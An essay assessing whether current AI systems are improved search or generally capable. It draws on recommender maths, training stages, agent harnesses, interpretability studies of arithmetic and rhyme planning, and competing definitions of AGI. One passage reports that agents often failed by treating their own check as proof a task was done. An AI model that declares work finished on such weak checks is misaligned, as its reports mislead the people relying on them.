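# Are current AI systems more than better search? Assessing their general capability

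## Narrow systems and general ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does things people would otherwise have to think about. Most AI systems have been narrow, meaning that each does one kind of task, such as ranking web pages or predicting what a customer will buy. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have also had systems that use the same underlying model to write essays, explain tax rules and fix computer programs. General capability means competence across many kinds of task, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Researchers disagree about how much of it the newer systems have. Some see these systems as a better way to find and rephrase what people have already written, others think they are broad but lack important abilities, and others think they are already general. Sceptics compare them with search engines and recommenders, so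 it makes sense to start with how those work.

### Search engines and recommenders

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google explains in its guide for website owners that programs called crawlers fetch pages, mostly by following links from pages they have already visited. The engine then analyses the text, images and video on each page and stores the results in an index. For each word, the index lists the documents that contain it, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. If "pipeline" occurs in documents 2, 5 and 9, and "leak" in documents 5, 9 and 14, the engine can find documents 5 and 9 for a query containing both words without reading the whole collection.

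The engine then gives each matching document a relevance score and sorts the documents by it. A simple score is based on how often the query words occur in the document, with more weight given to rare words. Google's PageRank, introduced in 1998, also used the links between pages, which let the engine favour popular and reputable sites, according to a 2025 news feature in Communications of the ACM. Google says it now uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. With any of these scoring methods, the engine returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote.

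A recommender also ranks existing things, but it works from behaviour instead of a query. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the method that did well in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The method represents each user and each item as a vector, a short list of numbers. Each number in an item's vector measures how much of some quality the item has, and the matching number in a user's vector measures how much that person likes the quality. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

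Suppose there are two qualities, comedy and action. A user with the vector (1, 0.5) likes comedy and cares half as much for action. A film with the vector (4, 1) is mostly comedy. The predicted rating is

1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

A mostly action film with the vector (1, 4) would score 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for the same user, so the recommender would show the comedy first.

Nobody has to tell the system what the qualities are. It learns both sets of vectors from past ratings, by making the following sum as small as it can over all the ratings it knows:

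Σ (r − q·p)² + λ(‖q‖² + ‖p‖²)

Here r is a user's actual rating of an item, q is the item's vector, p is the user's vector and q·p is the predicted rating. One common procedure goes through the known ratings one at a time, computes the error on each, and shifts both vectors slightly to reduce it. The λ term penalises large numbers, which makes the system less likely to fit quirks of the old ratings that will not recur in new ones. Working versions use roughly 20 to 100 qualities and also correct for averages, because some films please nearly everyone and some users are hard to please. The method cannot learn a vector for a user or film that has no ratings, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

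Search engines and recommenders are narrow in the same ways. Each has one objective (relevance to a query, or closeness to the ratings people give) and one type of output (an ordered list, or a number for each item). Each chooses among items that already exist, so a recommender can put a comedy at the top of the list but cannot write one. Narrow systems can still be sophisticated. The winning Netflix Prize entries that Koren and his co-authors helped build combined more than 100 sets of predictors, all to predict film ratings. Google now shows AI-written summaries above some of its search results, but the ranking engine underneath is still the natural point of comparison.

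### How developers make a language model

A language model also starts from a single objective, which is to predict text. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") arranged in layers. Given the words "the capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

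The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes this first stage as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, with billions or trillions of examples. Like a recommender, the resulting network has one objective and one type of output, and in that sense it could be called narrow. But text can contain a translation, a proof, a working program or a command to another machine, and a network that has to predict all of these benefits from learning any regularity that improves its predictions. Much of the dispute is about whether the regularities it learns amount to more than elaborate recall.

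Developers then train the model further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check, for instance that a sum is correct or that a program passes its tests. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

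That shift matters for the comparison with search. Text prediction rewards a model for resembling what people wrote, while rewarding correct results reinforces any method that produces them, including methods that appear in no training document. This does not show that models find many such methods, but describing current systems only as text predictors leaves out a stage of their training.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

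On its own, a model only outputs text. In the simplest sense, an agent is a model that takes actions and receives the results in a loop, but the term has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses that agents do tasks independently, while its competitor Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

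In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, works in a loop. The software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of available tools. If the user wants a diagram added to a project's documentation file, the model may reply with a request to run a command that prints the file. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool request. By then the main result may be the files the agent has changed, and the message may be just a one-line note that the diagram has been added. Web search is one of the tools on the list, so the search engine is a component that the agent uses.

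The prompt grows with every step, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. During a long task, the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory, replaces the history with a shorter version. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. One builds the model's input, another carries out the model's actions and records what happens, and the third decides when to stop. By this definition, an agent always consists of a model and a harness.

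A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its scores are usually reported under the model's name, but they can depend heavily on the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. The table shows how many tasks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved.

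| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude solves more tasks than its rival in OpenHands but only half as many in PI. Each result rests on one scored run per task, so chance could explain the five-task lead in OpenHands, but it is a much less likely explanation for the nineteen-task gap in PI. Part of the difference between the two results arises because PI sets no default time limit on commands. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 PI runs, counting all the models, hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI. A model reported as unable to do a task may therefore have failed because of a missing timeout. High scores can also mislead. If the test questions or answers were in the training data, a problem known as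 contamination, the score partly measures memory.

### Two meanings of "search"

People who argue over whether AI is "just search" often mean different things by "search". One meaning is retrieval, producing an answer by finding something stored, as a search engine does. The other is solution search, generating candidate answers to a problem and testing them.

Solution search is the older sense of "search" in AI research. *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls it a fundamental notion of traditional AI, used when the set of possible solutions is huge or even infinite, and criticizes researchers for paying a lot of attention to its speed and little to what it creates. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) formalizes it with three parts: a space of candidates, a target set within it, and an outside source of information that evaluates candidates. At each step the algorithm uses the evaluations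 so far to decide where in the space to draw the next candidate.

A courier who must visit 15 towns from a depot can visit them in about 1.3 trillion possible orders. The courier could retrieve an answer by looking up a good route that somebody has published, or search for a solution by proposing routes, measuring their length and repeatedly improving on the best. The route this search finds was always one of the possible orders, just as every possible novel is one of the possible strings of letters, but nobody had written it down or known that it was good.

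Saying that a system is "only search" is a real criticism if it means the system retrieves information, because its answers are then limited to what people have put into it. It is hardly a criticism of a system that searches for solutions, which may find things that no one knew. But searching for solutions doesn't make a system general, since a route planner does this and can only plan routes.

Language models do some of both, and the boundary is not always sharp. Retrieval from documents is easy to recognise. Many products fetch relevant pages and place them in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval from the weights is stranger, because the network has no index in which to look up an entry. Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing sceptic about the technology, made this point in a late 2022 post for Communications of the ACM, *Is ChatGPT Really a ‘Code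 Red’ for Google Search?*. Search engines are databases, he wrote, while language models learn relationships between bits of text and can join bits that do not belong together. Asked for a British comedy about Orthodox Jews, one chatbot of the time offered *A Mighty Wind*, which is neither British nor about Orthodox Jews. That product is long out of date, but the structural difference he described remains. A system that can wrongly join two pieces of text can also join them in a way that is new and correct.

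A chain of thought can look like a small-scale search for solutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as an example a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without explicit reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. An agent with tools can also test a solution by running it. It can write a program, run it, read the error and try again.

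How well solution search works depends on the quality of the test. In the formal account, all information about the target's location comes from the evaluation, which can mislead. Li and colleagues saw this in practice when many of the failures in their runs came at the very end, when the agent took its own check as proof that the task was done. One would expect solution search to work best where checking is easy and strict, as in programming and parts of mathematics, and to struggle where a good answer is hard to recognise.

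### Four ways of going beyond search and recommendation

Solving problems whose answers nobody has stored is, on its own, an easy standard to meet. A calculator meets it whenever it multiplies two long numbers that no one has multiplied before. The interesting cases are problems for which no one has supplied the procedure either.

A search engine covers every subject on which people have published, but it can do few kinds of task. It can find a model contract, a physics lecture and a repair manual, but it cannot draft the contract for a particular sale, solve a physics problem or fix a machine's software.

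A general system could also learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples or by trying things out, as people pick up a new card game by playing it. A recommender, by contrast, learns only people's tastes, and it needs a stock of ratings before it can begin, which is known as the cold-start problem.

Finally, a system could carry a long task through to the end. A search engine is finished once it returns a list of results, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and an early mistake can spoil later work. Success then depends heavily on noticing and repairing errors. In ten matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, agents responded to signs of failure by diagnosing or repairing the problem 81% of the time in successful runs and 56% of the time in unsuccessful ones. The sample is small and the direction of the difference is unsurprising, but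 returning a ranked list involves no comparable work.

A system may be strong in one of these abilities and poor in another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, would need all four, though its exact definition is disputed. The similar term "general-purpose AI" has a much weaker meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for systems that can perform a variety of tasks. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules but cannot draft a letter, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to several problems in biology.

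## The view that current AI is improved search

People who call language models improved search mean that whatever a model writes was in some sense already in its training text, and that users credit the model with the knowledge of the people who wrote that text. Few of them think that a model contains an indexed copy of the web.

### Who holds the view

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities for how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, so the image is only an approximation of the original. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who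 studies automated planning, calls what models do "approximate retrieval". In 2023 François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, described a model as a store of small programs, with the prompt selecting one and supplying its input.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in Science by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, is the fullest academic statement of the view. It groups large models with writing, print, libraries and markets, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The authors accept that models can do more than a search engine. Models can turn ornate prose into plain language or produce a new image, and the authors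 think they might reveal connections across fields that no single person could see. But the authors deny that a model is an intelligent agent, meaning something that acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world and sets itself new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could never be one, but they do not expect larger models of the present kind to become one.

One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, was blunter on his blog. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He says they do not reason or plan, and he compares fears that they will become uncontrollable intelligences to nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

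Most of these authors have kept their positions. Farrell and Shalizi repeat in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that treating large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender keeps the phrase "stochastic parrot" but denies ever having applied it to "AI", since she coined it for language models that people use to synthesize text. Chollet has partly changed his assessment. In December 2024 he said that OpenAI's o3 model could adapt to new tasks, an ability he had not seen in earlier GPT models.

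### The argument step by step

The authors differ in emphasis, but most of what they say fits one argument:

1. Training rewards a model for reproducing text that people wrote.
2. The model's outputs are therefore recombinations of that text.
3. A model does well on a task to the extent that its training text covers the task.
4. High test scores therefore measure coverage, and say little about tasks that the text does not cover.

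The first premise has a precise basis. In the first stage of training, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that "she put the kettle on the" continues with "stove" 70% of the time in the training text and with "table" the other 30%. A model that gives "stove" the probability p then scores, on average,

0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p).

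This comes to −0.69 when p is 0.5, −0.61 when p is 0.7 and −0.76 when p is 0.9. The score is highest at 0.7, so training towards a higher score moves the model towards the frequencies in the text. But this is only the first stage of training. Developers then reward preferred or correct answers, and Shalizi himself notes that training on human feedback aims at a different distribution from that of the original text.

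The second premise is harder to assess because most prompts don't exactly match anything in the training text, so the model has to fill the gap. Shalizi calls this smoothing, meaning that the model treats some different-looking contexts as similar and lets them share continuations. This may be a fair description for many prompts, but it leaves open how a model gets the exact answer to "36 + 59 =". Averaging over similar-looking sums gives a number in the right region, but getting exactly 95 takes either a stored answer or some kind of calculation.

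Farrell and colleagues support the third premise by arguing that a system built to match probabilities on average will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. Experiments have often supported this, and researchers who find model reasoning brittle commonly report that it depends on how often similar problems appear in the training data. People also do better at what they have practised, so the premise alone does not distinguish retrieval from ability. Much depends on whether "covers the task" means that the text contains the answer or that it shows how to find one.

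### Stored answers and stored methods

The retrieval view has two versions, which lead to different predictions. In the weak version, the model stores answers and returns the nearest one. In the strong version, which is closer to what Chollet had in mind, the model stores methods and recombines them.

| | The model stores answers | The model stores methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents that matter most | Those that contain the answer | Those that show how to get such answers |
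| Familiar problem with new numbers | Accuracy drops | Accuracy holds up |
| Inside the model | The question leads straight to the answer | Intermediate results appear on the way |
| What would refute it | Reliable answers to questions that no document answers | Success by a method that no document shows |

Researchers test the second row by altering benchmark questions, and the first and third by the methods described below.

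The strong version is much harder to refute, but it risks becoming empty. If "carry the one" and "try a simpler case first" both count as stored methods, then nearly every proof by a human mathematician is also a recombination of stored methods. To distinguish machines from people, proponents have to specify in advance how large the stored pieces are and how far a model can go in combining them. Otherwise they can explain any new success by adding to the list of methods the model must have stored.

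### Is it "just predicting the next word"?

A shorter argument, that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next word, is mistaken because reasoning can be a way to predict the next word. In a textbook with worked solutions, for example, the text after "therefore x =" is the solution, and a model could predict it by solving the equation or by memorizing the book. Both methods improve the training score, so the score doesn't determine which one a model ends up using.

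Shalizi's argument has the same gap. He says that it does not depend on what the models are like inside. The claim that models connect their users with the people who wrote old documents would be true however the models worked. But the claim that they do not reason or plan is about what happens inside them, so it needs evidence. His opponents need evidence too, because showing that prediction is compatible with calculation does not show that any actual model calculates.

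Kambhampati and his co-authors offered a more specific objection in 2024, quoted and discussed in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). A model takes the same amount of time to produce each token, whether the problem is easy or hard, and they argue that such a system cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Some problems do need more steps than others, so a fixed amount of computation limits what a model can work out within a single token. That limit does not show that everything a model does within it is retrieval, and a model that writes out intermediate steps gets more computation with every token it adds. *What's the plan?* also points out that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their planning is limited too.

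### Tracing answers back to training documents

If a model retrieves stored answers, the documents that contain those answers should matter most to its output. The obvious test is to delete a document, train the model again and see whether it still gives the answer. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

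influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and L(x) is its loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts it. The symbol ∇ stands for how each quantity changes as the network's weights change. H describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves as the weights change, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrains them.

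In a model with a single weight, if ∇L(x) is −1, H is 2 and ∇f is 0.5, the influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−1) = 0.25. Because ∇L(x) is negative, raising the weight improves the prediction of the document. The positive influence means that more emphasis on this document in training would have made the answer more likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

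For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for the slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope. One was JavaScript code containing the formula (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents like these ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

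A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, although the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The control questions make it unlikely that similar wording explains the result, though the researchers thought the formatting of the steps accounted for some of it.

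This counts against the idea that models store answers, at least for easy mathematics. It counts less against the strong version, which is that models store methods. Ruis and colleagues describe their findings as "unlike retrieval", but someone who holds the strong version could accept every number in the study and say that the researchers had found the stored methods.

The percentages also need careful interpretation, because a model cannot draw on an answer that is missing from the documents. When the team searched part of the sample, they found a full answer for only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. They found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20, but in documents that did not rank in the top 500. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the team might have missed rare, highly influential documents that contained the answers, though they think this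 unlikely for such simple sums. They also had to approximate H heavily, and they left out the later stage of training. To check the method, they removed high-influence documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random.

### Tracing the steps inside a model

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the steps a network takes to get from a question to an answer. A network's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers therefore train a second, more interpretable network to imitate part of the first. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time. A feature might be active when the text mentions Texas, or just before the name of a capital city.

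For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how features raise or lower each other's activity, remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or boost the same features in the original and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the technique on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

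If the model had only looked up a stored sentence about Dallas and Austin, changing a step in the middle should not have produced the capital of California. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorized shortcut alongside the two steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the case two-step symbolic reasoning. A sceptic could call it two look-ups in a row, and I see no experiment that would distinguish between these descriptions, since each step on its own is the recall of a fact. The experiment does show that the model put the facts together.

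The addition example is harder to explain as retrieval. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that it must end in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. The last-digit step is partly retrieval, since the model seems to have memorized the addition table for single digits, but the rest differs from the method taught in school. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation repeats how people describe addition, as a stochastic parrot would. But the model actually used a different procedure, which it cannot have learned just by copying what people write about adding numbers.

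The same last-digit features were active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 (the year before the journal's founding) plus 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with the "9 plus 9" features, the model predicted 1998 instead. A store of memorized sums or citations would not explain this very well.

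A third set of prompts bears on Bender and colleagues' claim that models combine linguistic forms without meaning. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that the languages shared, 20 were active in all three. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language it was using. The pieces the model combines are therefore more abstract than sequences of words. This doesn't show that its words refer to anything in the world, and the critics may have meant to deny only that.

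These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain how the model moves information between words, which in some cases is the important step.

### Planning a rhyme

Shalizi says that models do not plan, and Anthropic's rhyming example contradicts him most directly. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle to fit. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25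 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Maar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot repeat this on a closed model, so they studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used a simpler technique called steering. They recorded the model's average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a scaled-up version of the difference at a single point while the model was writing. Gemma 2, a Google model, had continued one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

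To test whether the earlier words in a line led up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written for couplets, removed the last word, and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. The team concludes that even models with a billion weights plan in this way.

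Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard and got a more mixed result. (Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic study.) They require that a representation of the later word cause the model to produce that word and shape the words in between. Being able to read the later word from the model's internal activity is not enough, since that would also be possible with a model that always outputs the same word. The second condition rules out cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a model may have "Austin" ready at the word "Texas" but can write "is" without it.

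In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". It should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting those features made them better, so the noun was affecting the article before it.

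The models did less well on couplets. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the words they wrote on the way to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words had. The models chose the ending early but then did little to prepare for it. This does not directly contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models, because they compared the rate of intended rhymes with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of a line. A weak effect could show up in the first comparison but not the second. For now, there is good evidence that models often choose a rhyme ahead of time, but much weaker evidence that small open models build a whole line towards it.

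### How general are the findings?

In the 2025 work, people had to group the features by hand, which limited the number of examples and meant the labels could reflect what they hoped to find. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that works directly on a network's neurons, grouping and describing them automatically. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) instead uses a language model to group features based on their descriptions. In 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the model produced a group for the intermediate step. The Dallas case was therefore not a fluke, though 100 versions of one kind of question are a narrow sample. Finding a group labelled "Texas" is also weaker evidence than changing that group and getting a different answer.

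The planning results give some support to the third premise, that success follows coverage. Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning mechanism that the models applied everywhere. They suggest that models learn to plan for one task at a time, starting with those that are common in the training text and matter most to the training score. A model may choose "an" correctly because articles are very common, and fail to prepare a rhyme because couplets are rare. Coverage here means how many chances the model had to learn a skill, not whether the training text contained the answer.

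They also suggest why this might change. In the first stage of training, the model always continues from the real text, so if it fails to plan for "an", it is given the right word anyway and its mistake doesn't affect what follows. When training rewards the result of text that the model wrote itself, a badly chosen early word can spoil the ending, so this training favors planning more strongly. Today's leading systems have had a lot of this second kind of training. The models in these studies are all older or much smaller, so they may be a poor guide to how the newest ones work.

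## The view that current AI is broad but incomplete

Many researchers accept that language models do much more than search engines but deny that the models are generally intelligent. They think the models lack particular abilities, such as learning from experience after training, and that skill in other areas does not make up for this. Some run or founded the companies that build the models, and several expect the gaps to close within a few years.

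### What its holders think is missing

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him stressing the word "all" in Davos in January 2026. In his view, such a system would have to invent a theory like general relativity, not just prove someone else's conjecture, and create a new genre of art instead of a pastiche. He also wants it to have physical skill, and thinks robots are still far behind athletes. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the more immediate gaps he named were continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training has ended), better memory and better long-term planning.

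Shane Legg, another of the laboratory's founders, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg proposes a test instead of a list of gaps. A system passes if it can do all the typical human tasks and if teams with full access to its workings search for months without finding a weak point.

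Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led a group that defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), one of his co-authors, with his help, examined where current AI falls short of that definition. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored zero on storing long-term memories and lost points for making up facts and for weak visual reasoning. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

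Gary Marcus, who had contrasted chatbots with search engines in 2022, gives a different list of shortcomings in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The paper says that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and become unreliable when conditions differ from those in training. It cites a comparison in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, the models stayed confident while people tended to be more cautious.

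Critics also argue that a right answer does not prove that a system has the ability being tested. Pigeons in a 1964 experiment learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly. This is a fair warning about test scores, but it cannot show that an ability is missing. To show that, the critics need tasks on which the models fail.

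| | Standard | Main gaps named |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Everything human minds can do | Continual learning, memory, planning, consistency, original theories and art, physical skill |
| Legg | What most people can do, for minimal AGI | Any weak point that testers can find |
| Hendrycks's group | A well-educated adult | Continual learning, visual reasoning, a sense of how objects behave, made-up facts |
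| Marcus | The same as Hassabis | Persistent goals, long reasoning, reliability, coping with the unfamiliar |

### Why one gap matters

The argument behind these lists is that general intelligence requires every ability in some set, and that being very good at one does not make up for lacking another. On this view, current systems are not generally intelligent because they lack at least one of these abilities, however well they do on the rest.

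The second step is easy to see in a job that needs several abilities at once. Suppose an assistant has to read a contract, recall what the client objected to in March and draft a reply. It succeeds at these with probabilities 0.99, 0.2 and 0.99. If the three are independent, the chance of doing the whole job is

0.99 × 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.196.

Perfect reading and drafting would raise the overall probability of success only to 0.2, whereas perfect recall would raise it to 0.98. The three probabilities average 0.73, which hides how much the weak recall matters. Hendrycks's group also averages scores across its ten abilities, but Khoja's forecast of AGI requires a score above 95%, and a system that scores zero on one ability can reach at most 90%.

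The first step is easier to dispute, because the conclusion depends on which abilities are in the set. Hassabis's list includes physical skill, but the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks's group do not. A system with no body could therefore be an AGI by the group's definition but not by Hassabis's.

### Notes and memory

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so each new session starts with the same network. Apparent memory usually comes from the harness, which can put earlier text into the prompt or let the model look things up in stored files. Khoja and Hiscott call using very long prompts this way a "capability contortion". They argue that it gives the impression of long-term memory but is not practical over weeks or months.

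Suppose an assistant generates 100,000 tokens of records a day and its prompt can hold a million, so the prompt is full after ten days. The harness then has to shorten the records or move them into a searchable file. A summary may leave out a detail that matters later, and a search finds only records that match the model's queries. Notes also preserve facts better than skills. A violinist can write down where her fingers go, but someone who reads her description will still need months of practice.

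Good engineering might make up for a missing faculty. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, provides some evidence for this. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 post from the consultancy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test makers' harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. But Forrester adds that what the model learns "dies with the run", so success over the length of a game is little evidence of how well this approach would work over a year in a job.

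Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. A gap in one agent's abilities would then matter less if another agent could fill it. But if none of the agents learns after training, the society has to keep all new knowledge in shared records, which have the same limits as notes.

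It also matters who adapts the software. A harness that serves every job can reasonably be counted as part of the system, but if engineers have to build a new one for each job, some of the generality comes from the engineers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related complaint, that current systems rely heavily on people to formulate tasks, judge results and correct mistakes.

### The jagged profile

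An AI system has a jagged profile if it performs at expert level on some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. Hassabis gives the example of systems that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make elementary mistakes when a question is worded a certain way. In February 2026, he said that human experts do not usually fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). An olympiad medal is therefore weaker evidence of school-level arithmetic skill in a model than in a person.

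Vision provides another example. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. When the models were given the problems as text instead, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they beat most people. Enlarging another kind of puzzle without changing its logic also hurt their performance. The models seem to have had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them.

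Those results are from 2025, and vision was improving quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o from May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 from August 2025 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. The newest models may not have the same weaknesses.

Current AI systems still seem to be uneven in ability. GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game but does not retain what it learned for the next session. Speaking about earlier models in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the technology "very jagged" and said it still struggled with some very basic tasks, R&D World reported. In early December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, though this is one heavy user's opinion. The lack of lasting learning is much better established for current systems than any particular elementary mistake,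 since developers can fix a mistake as soon as it becomes famous.

### Whether present methods can fill the gaps

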